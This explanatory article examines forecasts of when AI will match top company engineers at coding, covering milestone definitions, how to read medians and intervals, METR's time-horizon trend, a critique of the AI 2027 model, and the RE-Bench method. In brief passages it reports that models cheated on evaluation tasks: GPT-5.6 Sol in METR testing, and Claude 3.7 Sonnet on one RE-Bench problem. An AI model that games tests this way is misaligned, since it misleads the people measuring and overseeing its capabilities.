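# Forecasts of superhuman AI coders: why the dates range from 2027 into the 2030s and how to weigh them

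## What is being forecast and how a forecast date should be read

Forecasts of superhuman AI coders estimate when an AI system will be able to do all the programming work at a company that develops the most advanced AI models, at least as well as that company's best engineers. Forecasters single out programming because these companies build AI by writing code. A system that took over this work would probably speed up AI development, so later milestones would arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Estimates since 2025 have ranged from 2027 into the 2030s, and some forecasters have moved their dates by years in both directions.

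Much of that range appears within a single document. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set three estimates for the same milestone side by side in April of that year:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman coders will have arrived. The interval is the range of dates that the forecaster thinks is 80% likely to contain the true date. These are all-things-considered forecasts, meaning that each party ran a model and then adjusted the result for factors the model left out, such as geopolitics and the state of the economy.

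All three parties answered the same question in the same month from largely the same evidence, but their medians span five years. Most of that gap existed before they adjusted their models' results. Jurkovic's two models both gave a median of 2027, while the FutureSearch forecasters put their own numbers into one of those models and got 2032. Both then added a year. Lifland's models gave 2027 and 2028, but he settled on 2030, partly because he suspected that the models contained mistakes he could not yet name. The five-year gap is small compared with each forecaster's own uncertainty. Jurkovic's interval is the narrowest, and its bounds are fourteen years apart. All three intervals include every year from 2027 to 2040.

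Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he broke with OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster in an initiative run by the research institute RAND. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. METR, a research organisation, measures what AI systems can do on their own, especially how long a task they can finish. Jurkovic was a part-time intern there when he made his forecast. FutureSearch, a start-up, builds AI systems for forecasting, though its three contributors in April 2025 were human professionals. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects data on the computing power, prices and revenue behind AI, and combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities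 Index.

### The milestones

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host asked Lifland why the scenario had superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI the host meant, because the answer depends on the milestone. Four milestones matter here, and people use a fifth term, "AGI", for several different things.

The milestone in the April 2025 table is the superhuman coder, or SC. Lifland and Jurkovic count a system as an SC if the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could then run 6,000 copies, each finishing in a day what would take the best engineer 30 days. Speed is measured by time per finished task, so a system that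 typed at human pace but made far fewer false starts could in principle qualify. The tasks must span the specialities of all the company's researchers. They include implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that the forecasters expected companies to spend on automated research by then.

Much of this bar concerns speed and quantity rather than ability. In a correction added in December 2025, Lifland put the combined requirement at the equivalent of 27,000 times more engineers working in parallel. He assumed that speeding up a worker by some factor is worth the square of that factor in extra workers, which gives 30² for the speed and another 30 for the copies. The April 2025 forecasters had also estimated how long it would take to go from a system with the right abilities, at human cost and speed, to one that was fast and cheap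 enough. Jurkovic estimated 6 months, Lifland 6.9 and FutureSearch 13.5, all at the 2024 rate of AI progress. A forecaster who drops the speed and quantity requirement but agrees on everything else would therefore get a date some months earlier.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the automated coder (AC) milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition, in which AC systems running on 5% of the company's computing power would, without human coders, get as much done as today's human coders would without AI. The comparison is between two hypothetical companies, one with only AI coders and one with only human coders. A real company can keep both and could pass the milestone without dismissing any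 engineers, so headcounts are a poor guide to whether AC has arrived. The AI Futures Project made AC its headline milestone in December 2025 and regards the superhuman coder (SC) as similar but somewhat stronger.

Neither AC nor SC requires research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Lifland and Jurkovic nevertheless expected the first SC to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company. The superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, does require research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Under the more formal definition in the AI Futures Project's model, the system must already be an AC and, using 1%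 of the company's computing power, must supply as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's top researcher. In the group's April 2025 work, a SAR also had to match 30 times as many of those researchers working 30 times as fast. The December 2025 version has no such requirement, so SAR dates from before and after the change refer to different milestones.

TED-AI, short for top-expert-dominating AI, is broader. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, if given to a large technology company today with three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power. The group places artificial superintelligence, or ASI, above TED-AI and defines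 it as having a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional.

From easiest to hardest, the milestones are AC, SC, SAR and TED-AI. The order of SC and SAR is the least certain, because a SAR under the newer definition only has to be an AC, and a company could have excellent automated researchers that were still too slow or too expensive to count as superhuman coders. TED-AI probably comes after SAR, since it includes skills such as vision that matter much less for AI research.

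The time between milestones is itself a forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for SC and 2031 for TED-AI. At the turn of 2026, his medians were mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI, two and a half years apart. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts another milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development. The paper does not model coding and research taste as separate skills, and it treats the result as a forecast of AC or SAR. Its date matches Lifland's median for AC at the time, but if 99% automation is closer to SAR than to AC, it implies faster progress than his forecast does.

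Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of these terms. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced it with the narrower milestones, but uses it to mean TED-AI when plotting the history of its members' views. Surveys define AGI in other ways, and the wording can affect the answers more than the respondents' knowledge of AI does. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the group cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 for the point at which all human occupations could be fully automated, though many readers would take these descriptions for the same event.

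### Median, mode and interval

Even once the milestone is defined, a forecast is a spread of probability over many years, but people usually quote a single date from it. The choice of date makes a large difference because these spreads are lopsided, since the milestone cannot arrive in the past but may take decades.

Consider a forecaster who in April 2025 gives even odds of a superhuman coder by mid-2030, five and a quarter years away. Suppose the uncertainty about the wait follows a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell curve. One more number, the standard deviation of that logarithm, sets the width. With a value of 0.85 the rest is arithmetic:

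- The median is 5.25 years out, in mid-2030.
- The mode, where the curve peaks, is 5.25 × e^(−0.85²) ≈ 2.5 years out, in autumn 2027.
- The 10th percentile is 5.25 × e^(−1.28 × 0.85) ≈ 1.8 years out, around the start of 2027.
- The 90th percentile is 5.25 × e^(1.28 × 0.85) ≈ 15.6 years out, in late 2040.

The 80% interval therefore runs from about the start of 2027, three and a half years before the median, to late 2040, more than ten years after it.

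On this curve, 2027 is the most likely single year for a superhuman coder to arrive, with about 12.5% of the probability, slightly more than the 12.3% for 2028. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is roughly 22%, so this forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think a superhuman coder probably won't arrive by the end of that year. The same curve has a median of 2030. A reader who hears the most likely year (the mode) in one year and the median in the next will wrongly think that the forecast has moved by three years. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers made this mistake in January 2026.

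The mode also depends heavily on how sure the forecaster is. If the median stays in mid-2030 and the width falls from 0.85 to 0.5, the mode moves from autumn 2027 to spring 2029. A forecaster who becomes less certain but keeps the same median will therefore report an earlier most likely year. The median is safer for comparing forecasts, though it is not very informative without the interval.

Real forecasts have the same shape, often with a longer tail. Lifland's April 2025 interval ran past 2050, a decade beyond the curve above. The model he trusted more at the time had a median of December 2028 and a modal year of 2027. When he revised it a month later, the median moved 15 months to March 2030, but the peak barely moved, with 2027 and 2028 about equally likely. One cause of the long tail is that growth in computing power and in the research workforce will probably slow. As the AI Futures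 Project pointed out in reply to a reader, each step of progress then takes more calendar time, so the same uncertainty covers more years.

Forecasters sometimes set every input of a model to its median value and report the single date that results. This is simpler than running thousands of simulations with varying inputs, but the date can differ a good deal from the median of those simulations. Lifland's simpler model of April 2025, which extends the trend in task length, had a simulated median of August 2027. With all inputs at their medians, it gives January 2027 if each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last, and September 2028 if not.

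The median also moves later as time passes without the event. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the forecaster in the example has to discard the 22% probability assigned to dates before then and scale up the rest to total 100%. This moves the median from mid-2030 to the end of 2031. The only new evidence is that the event has not happened yet, and the original forecast has not failed, since it gave that outcome a 78% chance. A single 80% interval is hard to refute, but one can check a forecaster's record over many such intervals, of which about eight in ten should contain the true value.

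### What the forecasts take for granted

Many published dates are forecasts of when the milestone will arrive if certain conditions hold. In the headline chart of their April 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large-scale catastrophe (they mention solar flares, pandemics and nuclear war), no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The three medians in the table above come from a separate step, in which the forecasters tried to allow for factors outside their models. Dates from the chart and the table are therefore not directly comparable, even though both are for the same milestone in the same document.

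The difference can be large. Suppose the lognormal curve above assumes no slowdown, and the forecaster also sees a 20% chance that politics will cause a slowdown long enough to push the milestone well into the 2030s. The chance of arrival by mid-2030 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall median moves to early 2032, when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That is a year and a half later than the median without a slowdown, but the mode remains in autumn 2027.

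For a long time the AI Futures Project did not settle whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its members were assuming there would be none. In August 2026 it began giving dates conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Its members consider such dates more informative than a guess at how much governments or companies will slow progress. In the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues likewise say that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a weaker claim than an unconditional prediction of 2027, and how much weaker depends on how likely one thinks a slowdown is. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, treats joint action by companies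 or governments to slow or pause development as a real possibility that would lengthen these timelines.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions that prediction markets have to refund everyone's money when a question's condition is not met. Similarly, if governments halt the training of larger models in 2027 and no superhuman coder appears by 2030, a forecast that assumed no slowdown has been neither right nor wrong. Assuming no slowdown is a reasonable way to forecast a technology, but people will disagree afterwards about whether a delay was substantial or deliberate.

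### Inside the company or in public

The April 2025 forecasts estimate when the leading company will have *internally developed* a superhuman coder, which the public may learn about later. Most of the data come from publicly available models, so Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated from those and subtracted an estimate of how far ahead the companies' private models would be. Their median estimate was 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, a six-week gap that fits their estimate.

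A release lag of weeks hardly matters to a forecast for 2033. It matters much more when the forecast date is a year away, or if companies begin to hold back their strongest systems. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic's own prediction could take longer to judge from public evidence if the most powerful systems are not released quickly. The lag can also distort the measured trend. In November 2026 thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still read the recent record as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If no superhuman coder is on sale at the end of a given year, that is good evidence that none existed a year earlier, but weaker evidence about the last few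 months.

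## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can finish

The simplest way to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive is to extend a trend. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can finish, measured by how long the same tasks take people, has doubled every few months since 2019. To extend this trend, a forecaster needs to know how long a task AI can finish now, how quickly that length doubles, and how long it must become before an AI could do all of an engineer's coding. METR measures the first two, but the third is a judgment. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used the same model but chose required lengths more than eighty times apart.

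### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and records how often it succeeds. Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

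If h is a model's 50% horizon and t is the time a task takes people, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's original report put the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes k about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then succeed on 91% of four-minute tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

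The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human needs for the task, and the AI may need much less. The human times come from METR's contractors, who were new to the code in each task. On issues in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains why the required horizon can't be inferred from the human results. By METR's formal definition, people had a horizon of about an hour, barely longer than that of the best AI of early 2025, because contractors tended to give up on tasks they could not solve. The group thinks this is because people don't want to spend months on an artificial task for limited pay.

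METR also treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts and sometimes on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the rate that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

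### The measured trend

METR published its first series in March 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which uses more tasks and new testing software (METR, 2026). The table gives 50% horizons from Time Horizon 1.1 and from METR's later measurements.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour |
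| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The choice of tasks affects the figures more than this correction does. In METR's original series, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the result came out.

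Several doubling times are in circulation, mostly because people fit the trend over different periods. The last two columns below are arithmetic.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original series | about 7 months | 3.3x | 5.8 years |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7x | 3.6 years |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17x | 2.4 years |
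| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8x | 3.3 years |

The later readings include those of Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's figure is for the 80% horizon.

Estimates of the doubling time based on short periods can change a lot within months. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Five months later, METR used new tasks and newer models and estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

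Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. METR suggested in 2025 that companies had begun using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. METR thought this was more likely than not to keep growth above the old rate, but said it could be a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 release, puts the recent pace at about 10x a year, against about 3x before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and spending on it can grow only as fast as those budgets.

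The scale itself could also create an apparent speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a trend fitted across 2023 and 2024 probably overstates how fast they were improving. The flat stretch does not explain the roughly twelvefold rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year apart, because that rise happened entirely above it.

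The 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon over the same year. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure had been 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it doubled about twice in that year, while the 50% figure doubled more than three times. The slower growth matters for the April 2025 forecast because that forecast extends the 80% series, whereas most headline numbers come from the 50% series.

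### Where the measurements run out

The length of the test tasks limits how long a time horizon METR can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks driving the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. When a model succeeds on nearly all of them, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts new results, treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

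METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

In results METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models are improving rapidly and that the improvement is getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology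 Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The same article gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but METR gave it as seven.

Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer horizons, but it also makes the human completion times less reliable. METR can time a contractor for a day, but paying several engineers to spend months on the same project is much harder. The lengths of the longest tasks therefore have to be estimated, and an error in those estimates shifts all the longest horizons.

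### The April 2025 extrapolation by hand

Lifland and Jurkovic started their simpler model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025. They used 80% because AI abilities are uneven. They thought an AI as well-rounded as a human engineer would need a success rate somewhat below 50% on METR's measure to match one, but the systems of the time might need more than 90%. They expected a superhuman coder to need a rate between these two, and METR already reported horizons at 80%.

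They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's 7 months for 2019–2025, 3.5 months in METR's data from 2024 onward, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

They disagreed about the required horizon. Jurkovic chose 1.5 working months, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years. He pointed out that METR's contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake people at many coding tasks early. Even a one-month horizon would probably let AI automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

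Lifland first thought an AI would need to handle six-month tasks in real work at a company. He raised this to ten working years on METR's scale because METR's tasks have clearer feedback than real projects, and its contractors were competent but were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. His interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the upper end reflects his doubts about how well METR's tasks represent real work, not the length of an actual software project.

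The rest is arithmetic. A working month is 160 hours and a working year is 2,000.

- Jurkovic's 1.5 months are 240 hours, or 960 times the starting 15 minutes. That takes log₂(960) ≈ 9.9 doublings, or 44.6 months at 4.5 months each, which gives December 2028.
- Lifland's ten years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting point. That takes 16.3 doublings, or 73.3 months, which gives April 2031.

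Lifland and Jurkovic gave probabilities of 45% and 50%, respectively, to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. They gave 45% and 40% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. That puts 9.9 doublings at 29.2 months, or August 2027, and 16.3 doublings at 36.9 months, or April 2028. As n grows, the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, and AI reaches any finite length a forecaster requires before then.

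The remaining 10% went to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The table adds that case, along with METR's long-run and fastest doubling times, all starting from a task length of 15 minutes in March 2025.

| Assumption | 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 working years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 89 days, constant | August 2027 | March 2029 |
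| 4.5 months, constant | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 7 months, constant | December 2030 | September 2034 |
| 4.5 months, each doubling 10% longer | February 2031 | March 2039 |

These dates range from 2027 to 2039 even though they all assume the same starting point. How much the required horizon affects the date depends on the shape of the curve. With a constant 4.5-month doubling time, Lifland's stricter requirement delays the date by 29 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the delay is less than eight months. A forecaster who is confident in superexponential growth can therefore give a fairly precise date with only a rough estimate of the required horizon, but for other forecasters that estimate matters a great deal.

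The full model also adds a median of 4 months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies' internal models are ahead of their released ones. Its assumption that AI speeds up AI research along the way has a much larger effect. With Lifland's median inputs, the full model gives January 2027 and September 2028, while the calculation by hand gives April 2028 and April 2031. The cost and release adjustments together add almost three months, so the assumed speed-up must have brought one date forward by about a year and a half and the other by nearly three years. The case that the forecasters labelled "exponential" was therefore not exponential in calendar time.

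### titotal's critique and what the forecasters changed

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, went through the forecast's code and published a long critique, much of it about the superexponential curve.

One complaint was that the forecast barely changes with the starting task length. Suppose AI systems in March 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and so needed 36 more doublings. With a constant doubling time, the date for meeting Lifland's requirement would move from 2031 to 2044. On the superexponential curve it would move only from April to December 2028, because all the doublings together take 45 months. The superexponential forecast therefore depends very little on METR's measurement of current ability and almost entirely on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time. The April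 version treated that 10% as a fixed number, with no uncertainty.

titotal also found little support for choosing this curve over others. The forecasters cited the faster growth since 2024, but the data points were few and a one-time jump would fit them too. They argued that the gap between internal and public models had been shrinking, but that makes growth in public models look faster than it really is. To show how little the past data settle, titotal fitted two curves that matched them about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

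A graph published with *AI 2027*, and later shared by its authors, also caused confusion. It showed a smooth superexponential line through METR's data, but the line did not come from the forecasting model. Each doubling was 15% easier than the last according to the caption, compared with 10% in the model. Readers still tested the forecast against the graph. In the discussion under tdo's post in August 2025, one commenter took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential model, since the line on the graph reached four hours by the end of that year. The result was evidence against the graph, but weaker evidence against the forecast, which gave superexponential growth a probability of 45% or less and spread its dates over decades.

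Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent typical runs of the model, and the forecasters withdrew the argument about internal models. They also paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic, for finding mistakes. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to Johnson, which moved its median from August 2027 to February 2029. Better modelling of diminishing returns to research accounted for about 13 months of that delay, and allowing superexponential growth to begin later accounted for another five. In the revised model, superexponential growth starts immediately in only a quarter of the simulations and becomes more likely as horizons lengthen. Lifland also added uncertainty to the 10% figure.

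titotal's check of how the model fitted the past exposed a further error, in the code for how much AI speeds up research. The forecasters had meant the *extra* speed to grow exponentially, but the code applied this growth to the whole multiplier. If research today runs at 1.1 times its unaided pace and will run at 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives, the intended multiplier halfway there is 1.87. The code gave 3.06. Correcting this moved the median by about nine months.

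AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group's full reply of December 2025, reports that all the fixes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group calls changes of this size normal in a young field. Still, the median moved 27 months within the year, more than the 20-month gap between the superexponential and constant cases with Lifland's median inputs. The original 80% interval, which ran from 2025 to 2039, prepared readers for a shift this large better than the median did.

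The forecasters now think they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. One of their arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a finite amount of progress can only produce that if doubling the horizon gets easier. They also argue that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and error correction, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new skills.

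This dispute is partly about what a horizon measures. The forecasters define a ten-year task as one that takes people ten years, so an AI that can do everything people can do has no upper limit on its horizon. Some critics treat the horizon as a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, so they think there will always be harder tasks and an infinite horizon makes no sense. METR's published definition is based on human time, which favours the forecasters. But METR also scores an AI on its absolute success rate, and if that rate keeps falling as tasks lengthen, the horizon stays finite however good the AI is. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this difficulty themselves in April 2025.

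The forecasters give good reasons to expect the doublings to get easier at some point. Their arguments don't show that this had already begun with 15-minute tasks, or that 10% is the right rate. Those two assumptions move the forecast from April 2031 to April 2028. Lifland accepts that the case is stronger at long horizons. The revised model, in which the change can come later, fits the arguments better than the original did.

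titotal's broader conclusion was that people should not make life decisions based on a model with so little empirical support, and should prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group replied that such decisions contain a forecast either way. Someone who enters law school without considering AI has implicitly assumed that it will not transform the profession soon. That is a fair defence of making estimates, though it does not make this particular curve any more likely.

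### Tasks that are easy to check

The calculations above treat an AI system as having one horizon at each success rate. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that the horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. He considered software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that the 50% horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he found a gap of well over 100 times plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

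His explanation is that an AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep fixing its mistakes, even if it makes many, until the tests pass. Companies can also train models more easily on tasks that a computer can grade. In his own trials, on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, AI systems using his custom software completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and he had to remind the systems of their priorities and nudge them to continue. On a hard research problem where results were also easy to check but good ideas mattered more, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress.

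These are one researcher's estimates, made without METR's timed human baselines. They are for a 50% success rate, and he thought the 90% horizon on the same tasks was much shorter, probably hours or days. But even a rough factor of 20 makes a fixed horizon requirement unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or the 1.5 working months that Jurkovic required, though he required it at an 80% success rate and on METR's tasks. The model had therefore arguably reached his number on one kind of software work, but it was not a superhuman coder.

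Greenblatt thinks most research at AI companies is not of this kind, because checking the results takes expensive experiments, or because designing and interpreting the experiments takes judgment. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, he puts the horizon at a half to a third of METR's figure. His estimated horizon for the same AI systems is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software than on a company's ordinary work. That gap is five to six doublings, or about two years if each doubling takes 4.5 months.

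A required horizon is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of tasks. Lifland's ten years already included such a correction, since he thought real work required a horizon of six months and multiplied that by 20. If he had multiplied by Greenblatt's two or three, the calculation with constant doublings would have given early 2030 instead of April 2031. The comparison is loose because Lifland's factor also allowed for METR's contractors being weaker than the best engineers.

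Greenblatt also believes that the length of easily checked tasks that AI can finish is already growing superexponentially, because an AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working for as long as a task requires. If he is right, this is the first good evidence for the growth pattern that *AI 2027* assumed. But mistakes are easiest to find in these tasks, so the same change could come much later in work that is hard to check.

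Others see the gap between tasks as a reason for later dates. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the research tasks AI can handle inside companies, and that the gap is widening. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. Greenblatt and Naam agree that AI does much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of AI development companies can turn into such tasks.

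METR's November update included some tasks at the other extreme. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, the models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

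## Estimating the gaps between benchmarks and real engineering work

The time-horizon method combines every difference between METR's tasks and an engineer's real job into one number, the required horizon. The second method of April 2025, benchmarks and gaps, estimates these differences one at a time. The forecasters first estimate when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and then add the months needed to close each remaining gap. Lifland gave this method considerably more weight because it makes the gaps explicit. Jurkovic used it to get 2027, Lifland 2028 and FutureSearch 2032, so comparing their inputs shows where they disagreed.

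### RE-Bench and its saturation date

METR built RE-Bench from seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics chip or training the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each problem comes with working code and a scoring function that participants can run at any time. METR converts the results to a common scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. People's median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI result was about 0.6, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached when it made several attempts at each problem and only the best one counted.

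Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven problems, one because a model could succeed by luck with enough attempts, and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 at no more than the cost of a human. Estimates of the highest achievable scores averaged 1.67, so 1.5 looked attainable. A score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of the human attempts, and the forecasters thought the best human would average about that in eight hours.

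A system with that score could still be far from doing an engineer's job. A typical solution changes about 250 lines of code. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the tasks as very "clean", with good feedback and little to do in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that agents at this level would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

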